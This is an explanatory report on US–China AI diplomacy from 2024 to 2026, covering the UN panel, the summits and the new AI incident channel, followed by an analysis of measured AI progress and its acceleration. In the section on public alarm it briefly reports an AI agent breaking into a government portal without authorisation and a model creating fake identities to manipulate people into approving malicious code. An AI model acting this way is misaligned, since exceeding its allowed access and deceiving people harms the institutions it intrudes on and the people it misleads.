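The United States came to oppose the UN's AI panel and Dialogue. It had let the resolution creating them pass in August 2025, but in February 2026 it insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's members. They were approved by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to keep to its core missions, such as peace and human rights. The Inquirer quoted an American objection that such bodies "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes". Two of the panel's 40 experts were from the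 United States, the most the rules allow, according to a list published by IISD, a research institute. China's representative asked the panel to concentrate on helping countries build their AI capacity.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its chairs counted more than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

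Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the six months of consultations before the Dialogue drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. That makes the Dialogue an unlikely place to negotiate limits on the most advanced models, even if its mandate allowed it.

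The panel presented its first report at the Dialogue, less than five months after its appointment. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the scientific report begun at Bletchley, chaired the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. According to the report, governments need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear they may be too late. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence.

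*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the Dialogue as a rare opportunity at a time when other routes to cooperation were closing. At a policy forum later in July (summarised by Tanner and colleagues), several participants saw it as the first real chance for developing countries to influence global AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The next session will be in New York in May 2027.

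### China's proposed world AI organisation

China was meanwhile trying to found its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi promoted the idea at an Asia-Pacific summit that autumn. At the next Shanghai conference, in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, about a year after Li's proposal. In August, Tanner and colleagues still described the organisation as "proposed", with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai.

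China presents the organisation as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation and narrow the gap in AI capabilities. Participants at the July forum noted that it had few African members and no Western ones, and some thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. An agreement to found an organisation can still matter, as the IAEA Statute did, even if it limits nobody's weapons. But the IAEA included both superpowers from the start, and the United States is not a member of this organisation.

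The United States launched its own grouping, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, and its declaration is also non-binding. Several forum participants worried that the two groupings would divide AI governance into an American and a Chinese camp.

### Trump and Xi in Busan and Beijing

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Xi told Trump there was "good potential" to work together on several subjects, including money laundering, AI and infectious diseases, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the deal covers tariffs, rare earths, soybeans and the ingredients of fentanyl, but does not mention AI.

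Their next meeting was in Beijing on 14 May 2026, two years to the day after the Geneva talks. This time neither government's main summary mentioned AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) covers trade, Taiwan and the overall relationship. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft and farm exports.

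News of the AI talks came out separately. On the day of the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). Five days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had agreed on a government dialogue on AI, and said the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The United States had still issued no similar statement the following week, when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*.

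As at Woodside, American officials stressed risk and Chinese officials stressed development. They also disagreed about who would lead. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would not be having such discussions if China were ahead in AI, and that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world". According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong, a researcher at Fudan University, wrote the same day that China would not accept a place in frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

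Two changes since Geneva had probably made talks easier. Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and banks had hurried to repair their systems. This gave Washington a danger to discuss that did not come from Beijing. An essay from a prominent Chinese foreign policy think tank cited the same model as a case of AI's growing risks. The United States had also slightly relaxed its position on chips when Trump signalled in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China its H200, an advanced but not top-level chip. CSIS reports that none had apparently arrived by May because Beijing restricted purchases, and the American trade representative said the leaders had not discussed export controls.

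Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. In late July Quartz (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that he would lead the American side. The two governments had not yet settled the agenda, the location or the other participants, and China was still deciding which ministries to send. Asia Society had pointed out in June that neither government had a single body with both the ability to test AI models and authority over national security, so each had to assemble a delegation from several agencies.

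In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former White House official who worked on China, called the Biden administration's one attempt at talks "shambolic" and wanted the two sides to take the time to agree on an agenda before meeting again. Even with the delay, the time from the presidents' agreement to the talks was shorter than the 181 days between Woodside and Geneva.

### The 28 months between rounds

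The gap ran from 14 May 2024 to about 20 September 2026. Biden was president for the first eight months and Trump for the remaining twenty. According to the UN panel's report, AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have doubled four to seven times during the gap.

American and Chinese officials met often in the meantime. Bessent said in an interview reproduced in Geopolitechs' *U.S.–China Trade Talks in Paris* that he and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, had held six meetings on the economy by the time they met in Paris before the Beijing summit. They spoke again on 30 July 2026 about rare earths, farm products and other trade disputes, according to Transport Topics' *U.S.-China call lays groundwork for upcoming Trump-Xi meeting*. The September talks on AI were part of the eighth round of these trade consultations. China's commerce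 ministry described them as the first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments therefore had a working channel for most of Trump's term and held seven rounds of talks before using it for a dialogue on AI.

Twenty-eight months is therefore a fair measure of the time between rounds, but the two countries did have contact on AI in between. Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear decisions in Lima, Xi raised AI with Trump in Busan, and both governments took part in the multilateral summits. There may have been private contact as well, as there was before the Lima pledge. The interval between the leaders' understandings on AI in Lima and Beijing was 544 days, or about 18 months. However, the two countries had no regular meeting at which officials responsible for AI could follow up on what their leaders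 had said.

Experts outside government kept meeting. By mid-2026, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had run a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. Diplomats call such meetings "Track II" and official ones "Track I". R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part, told Hass that the meetings depended on mutual interest, since neither government trusted the other. He saw their main advantage as letting participants explore ideas in detail while their governments remain free to disown the results. Hass added that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, while others achieved a great deal.

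Some ideas in these circles resembled what governments later agreed. In May 2026 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who appeared with Edelman at a UN conference that summer to discuss the dialogue, called a sweeping US–China framework unrealistic. According to AI Safety in China, she recommended narrower steps, including joint exercises, technical exchanges on safety testing and a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. The governments agreed on an incident channel four months later. The proposal existed before the officials met, but no public evidence shows that they took the idea from her or from the Brookings talks, and several other Chinese experts had suggested something similar.

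## The US–China dialogue and incident channel, September to December 2026

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in New York on 20 September 2026, 859 days after their first round in Geneva. Within a week their governments had agreed to continue the talks and to set up a line for warning each other of AI incidents. In November, after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI that does not appear in the Chinese account of the meeting.

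### Public alarm in September

Earlier in September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and publicly accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes the fears that followed and mentions two incidents from the summer. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August, it emerged that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

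After Coxon's resignation, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI. Amodei argued that such regulation would require the United States and China to cooperate, although he also wanted to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power.

Neither government liked the idea at first, and each suspected that restraint would benefit the other. Trump dismissed fears for human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China in the AI race. China's leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States.

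Trump and Xi had agreed to the talks in May, and Bessent was preparing to lead the American side by late July, so the alarm does not explain why the talks took place. But it may have influenced what the officials discussed. The summer's incidents gave them recent examples of AI models doing harm nobody had asked for, the kind of event a warning line might cover.

### The American proposal in New York

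Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters. The bank had lent them the space because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of midtown Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent suggested each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. He presented this as a means of communication, not as anything like a treaty. He told reporters that the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, which is roughly the purpose of a confidence-building measure.

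Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and the equipment to make them. The Chinese delegation had made those controls one of its main complaints in Geneva, so its willingness to continue without discussing them was a real change. But the AI talks were now part of wider trade consultations, and Chinese officials could still raise the chip controls elsewhere in those consultations.

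The Chinese side revealed little about the talks. Li called them "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. Xinhua listed AI-related issues beside trade and investment but did not address the American proposal. The two sides agreed to meet again on AI but set no date, place or format. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that, despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft, experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity.

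Before the talks, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that the American side also wanted AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. The texts the governments published at the end of the week did not include that idea.

### What the two governments published

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the second day he told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue on AI and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", ChinaTechNews.com reported. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, for the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, that as of the last afternoon the visit seemed to have ended without a formal agreement on AI. The White House issued its fact sheet late that night, and the Chinese government released its own text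 on 26 September.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
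| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one "for AI incidents" |

The two versions match almost sentence for sentence, so officials very probably negotiated the wording together. After Woodside and Geneva, each government had described a different conversation. The phrase "risks and benefits" also looks like a compromise, because American officials had always stressed the risks and Chinese officials the benefits.

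The obvious difference between the US and Chinese accounts is the name they use for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz reported that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. But the Chinese text keeps "AI", and China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the change and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

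The new name could make it unclear what the dialogue covers. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that is far more capable than people at almost everything, while Trump uses the term for all AI. An American official who spoke of an "SI incident" could therefore mean either a fault in an existing chatbot or the loss of control over a much stronger future system.

A smaller difference is that "by November" could include a meeting in October, while "in November" could not. Both texts refer to a "next" exchange, which implies that the New York talks were the first, as China's commerce ministry had already counted them.

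Nothing in either text suggests that the governments meant to bind themselves legally. Together the texts amount to a political declaration that the governments will create a confidence-building measure. The channel reached the third step on the scale on 26 September, once both governments had announced it. That was six days after Bessent proposed it in New York, compared with 190 days for the hotline. However, the hotline negotiators produced a binding memorandum with an annex on equipment, while the Americans and Chinese produced one sentence. The two governments may also have discussed the idea privately before September.

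China listed the AI agreement as one of eight outcomes of the visit. It also announced that the two countries' armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The memorandum would be separate from the incident channel, although a failure of military AI might well concern both. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit but noted that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

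### What remains unspecified about the channel

The United States and China have so far published much less detail than the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents contained. That agreement named the events that Washington and Moscow had to report, required immediate notice and relied on a hotline that already worked. The September 2026 texts include a promise to set up a channel but do not oblige either government to use it.

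It is not clear what would count as an incident. Berkowitz pointed this out the day after the White House released its fact sheet, and the question was still open seven weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By then Bessent had called for each government to be able to warn the other quickly when something went seriously wrong with "its models". His wording suggests each government would report on models from its own country. It leaves open what would happen if criminals in a third country used a Chinese model to attack an American bank, since Beijing might not know about the attack.

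The summer's break-in at the Australian portal shows why the threshold matters. It was serious for Australia but probably not a national security event for the United States or China, so Washington might not have had to mention it under Bessent's original proposal. A lower threshold would cover more such cases and give each side earlier notice of new kinds of failure. But it would also require governments to tell a rival about weaknesses in their most valuable models, and they would be tempted to say as little as possible.

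The governments also have not said who would staff the channel. Finance and trade officials negotiated it, but they are not the obvious people to judge at short notice whether a model has escaped its developers' control, and neither government has a single agency suited to the job. Both American incidents of the summer involved companies' models. In similar cases, a government could warn its rival only after the company had reported the incident or the government had discovered it independently.

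The third gap concerns what follows an alert. The published texts do not require the receiving government to reply or the sending government to supply technical details, and they contain no promise to delay retaliation while the two sides work out what happened. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American power company's network, Beijing could say it was an accident, but that would help only if officials in Washington had some reason to believe it.

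### Bessent's agenda for the dialogue

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the SI Dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

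The part about testing was new. At Bletchley, China had stayed out of the plan for governments to help test new models, and the September texts did not mention testing. An exchange of methods would still involve much less than joint tests or inspections, because neither side would see the other's results. But if the two countries wanted to agree that a model was too dangerous to release, they would first need similar ways to measure the danger.

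Bessent was describing American expectations, but Trump sounded less keen. At the September summit, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year on 19 November, talking for about an hour alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that Trump's opening remarks covered farm exports, the Strait of Hormuz and Iran's nuclear programme. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to begin with an issue where they could easily show results.

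According to the Chinese readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The readout does not mention the incident channel, any round of the dialogue or any agreement on military AI.

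Reports soon claimed that the presidents had agreed to more on AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish minimum guardrails, but also that the leaders had not gone into a definition of superintelligence. According to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi wanted to work together on AI safety rules. These reports show that the presidents were interested in the subject, but they are poor evidence of an agreement, since there is no sign of a published text defining the guardrails.

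The same day, Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. The three leaders declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not mention AI. The omission is striking because Biden and Xi had already agreed in Lima that humans must control nuclear decisions, and a trilateral text on nuclear war was an obvious place to ask Russia to say the same. Russia had opposed similar language before, so Washington and Beijing may have tried to include it and failed, or may not have tried.

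The leaders set no timetable for the nuclear dialogue and announced no arms control talks. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Bessent's account of military decisions

On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that an agreement between Trump and Xi on military AI was one of the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that no major military operation should start "without a human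 being involved".

These statements do not all mean the same thing. A rule for any military decision would cover a drone's selection of a single target, while a rule for major operations would cover the order to begin an attack but might not cover the targets the drone selects afterwards. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used in Lima, because an officer who is only notified of the machine's decision is arguably involved in it.

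Even on the narrow reading, the understanding would go beyond Lima by covering conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones. It would also change both countries' positions, since they had declined nine months earlier to endorse the A Coruña principles on military AI. But the evidence for it is much weaker. In Lima both governments reported the same commitment, while after Shenzhen the closest Chinese statement was Xi's general call for human control of AI, which did not mention the armed forces.

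The table separates the points that both governments made public from those that rest on American accounts.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | White House fact sheet, September | Government text, September |
| Incident channel | White House fact sheet, September | Government text, September |
| AI under human control, in general terms | Bessent's speech, 10 November | Xi, Shenzhen readout |
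| Shared use of "super intelligence" | White House fact sheet, September | Foreign ministry "respects" the American term |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent's speech, 10 November | Not in the September text or the Shenzhen readout |
| Humans involved in major military decisions | Bessent's interview, 20 November | Not in the Shenzhen readout |

On this evidence, the military understanding does not yet count as a joint declaration, the second step on the scale. It would if Beijing confirmed it in similar words. Chinese officials may have left it out because the presidents discussed it only informally, or because they understood it differently from Bessent.

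### New chip restrictions and Trump's opposition to global rules

On 16 November, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to limit China's remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips can rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The rule restricts large-scale use of these centres by companies headquartered in China, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). It also requires licences for certain exports of advanced computing equipment to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

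Bessent saw no conflict between the restrictions and the talks. In his CNBC interview he argued that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, and that competition would not affect the understanding on military decisions. The events of the autumn partly support him, since Xi met Trump as planned and still called for cooperation on AI safety. But the restrictions limit what the two sides can usefully discuss, because Chinese officials have good reason to withhold details of how they train and test their models from a government that is trying to slow them down.

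At the APEC leaders' meeting, Trump also opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the two presidents' approaches as opposites, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation. His position is consistent with a private line to Beijing, which restricts no American company, but is harder to reconcile with any shared safety rules that limit what companies may build.

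### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, which they had been discussing for 13 years. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to prepare a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

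The decision is procedural and limits no weapons. Guterres asked in 2023 for a binding ban by 2026. If the experts take all the time they have, they will finish in late 2028, 15 years after the discussions began, and a treaty would still need signatures and ratifications.

The UN talks are about machines that pick their own targets, while the US–China understanding, as Bessent described it, is mainly about who decides to start an operation. A government could keep to that understanding and still build as many autonomous weapons as it liked. The UN process is slower and includes many more states, but it should eventually produce a common text, whereas the United States and China have not published one on military AI.

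### The November round and the Miami summit

As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no public report that officials held a separate round of the dialogue in November. They may have met without announcing it, or the presidents' meeting may have served as the "next exchange". The South Korean news agency Yonhap expected the latter in the September report that Prokerala carried, and Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. If the presidents' meeting was the second round, it lasted one hour and also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan, which would have left little time to discuss methods of testing AI models.

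There also appears to be no report that the incident channel is working, so it has a date for the third step on the scale but not the fourth. By 5 December, 70 days had passed since both governments announced it. The Cold War hotline went into service 71 days after the agreement was signed, but its negotiators had settled the technical details before signing.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expected them to address tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side and the future of their trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. The AI talks began as part of the same trade consultations, so a tariff dispute could interrupt them too, much as American weapons sales to Taiwan led China to suspend arms control talks in 2024.

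## How far AI advanced over the same three years

Between the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and early December 2026, the best public AI models went from completing software tasks that take a skilled person minutes to completing ones that take days. Two measures, the length of task a model can complete and a score that combines many benchmarks, cover most of that period. Since the summer of 2026, internal data from Anthropic and OpenAI have suggested that progress is speeding up.

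### Task length

METR, a non-profit research institute in California, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the institute first pays experts in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

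chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model has a two-thirds chance on a one-hour task and a one-third chance on a four-hour task.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The horizon applies only to self-contained tasks that a computer can score, not to everything a person can do in two hours. The human times come from people new to the material, so an employee who knew the project would often be quicker.

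GPT-4, the best model available at the time of Bletchley, had a horizon of about five minutes on METR's original tasks. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released the day before the Geneva talks, reached about nine minutes. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released less than four weeks before the Lima meeting reached just under half an hour. By August 2025, GPT-5 had reached 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about one hour to four and a half hours.

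The estimates have become much less precise since then. In February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and its data file now gives about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Since May, METR has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The estimated doubling time depends on the period and the tasks:

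| Period | Estimated doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | About 210 days | Original tasks |
| 2024 | About 185 days | Original tasks |
| January to August 2025 | About 135 days | Original tasks |
| Since 2023, current estimate | 129 days (104 to 158) | Revised tasks |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025). METR revised its tasks in January 2026, and that change alone cut its estimate for the years since 2023 from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026).

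The trend gives only a rough estimate for September 2026 and today. A doubling time of 129 days, counted from Anthropic's release of Opus 4.6 on 5 February, gives about 42 hours on 26 September, by which time both governments had announced the incident channel, and about 61 hours on 5 December. The interval around the doubling time gives a range of 33 to 57 hours for September and 45 to 90 hours for December. The true uncertainty is larger because the starting figure for Opus 4.6 is also very imprecise.

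Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models were progressing through the 2-to-30-minute range between the Bletchley and Lima meetings, so the sixfold rise in task length over those months probably exaggerates how much they improved.

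### Scores across many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from different benchmarks. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. The points have no natural unit, and a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same gain in ability as a rise from 160 to 170.

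GPT-4o scored 128.8 on the index, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3. Claude's score may understate how capable the best model was at the time of Lima, because it leaves out reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released its first, o1-preview, that September. From then on, the best score rose about 14 points a year, roughly twice the earlier rate. If the earlier rate also held in the months before GPT-4o, the best model at the time of Bletchley would have scored around 125.

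Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on its release in November 2026, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November. The previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain takes about four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new record within days.

| Date | Time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | About 5 minutes | About 125 (estimate) |
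| Geneva, May 2024 | About 9 minutes | 128.8 (124.2 to 130.7) |
| Lima, November 2024 | Just under 30 minutes | 134.3 (129.9 to 138.7), without reasoning models |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | About 42 hours (extrapolation) | At most 169 |
| 5 December 2026 | About 61 hours (extrapolation) | 174 |

The first three time horizons come from METR's original tasks and the last two from its revised ones, so the table gives only an approximate growth rate.

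### Evidence of acceleration

There is good evidence that AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI compared four measures of capability and found that three began to rise faster at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on the coding test WeirdML V2, rose at a steady rate. That test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions.

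It is harder to tell whether AI is now speeding up its own development. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

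The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR found that it was rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

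*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong thread begun in 2024, offers a plausible alternative explanation. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, with its first reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have benefited later from the same kind of training. METR also thinks factors other than AI assistance probably influenced the change in late 2025.

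If the speedup is a delayed gain from reasoning, Anthropic's pace should be faster but steady, whereas if it comes from AI's help, the pace should keep rising as the models improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule out a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. That may be right, but it does not answer nostalgebraist, who already assumes a lasting increase in speed.

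OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

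A sevenfold speed-up in loss does not mean that ability also sped up sevenfold. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss leaves this stage out.

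The cause of OpenAI's sudden improvement is also uncertain. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once in a model finished around March 2026. If so, the fast decline could end once the company has caught up. The Epoch index and METR's own index show no matching break in trend. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use long outputs to solve problems, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

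A more direct test is how often AI agents finish the work researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users. Because these are real tasks, the figures are more relevant than benchmark scores. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so some of the rise could come from better choices.

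The Anthropic assessment, OpenAI's loss data and OpenAI's task records all suggest that progress has sped up, but by different amounts. Together they best fit a moderate speed-up since late 2025, caused partly by AI assistance. The evidence is much weaker for a lasting sevenfold increase, or for the idea that AI already drives most of its own progress.

### Forecasts of highly capable AI

In October 2023, a month before Bletchley, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047 (Grace et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). A similar survey the year before had given 2060. But the researchers' combined forecast for full automation of occupations, rather than tasks, was 2116. Because such similar questions produced such different dates,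 no single date from the survey deserves much confidence.

Forecasting platforms gave earlier dates. In December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2031, according to Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025). Metaculus defined AGI by a list of tests, which is an easier standard to meet than outperforming people at everything.

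The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding in early 2027 and then AI research within the year. That December, the group pushed back its forecast for full automation of coding by about three years, mainly because it now expected AI to speed up research less before then. Mowshowitz considers the speed-up measured in METR's assessment of Anthropic to be several months ahead of the original scenario, and reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

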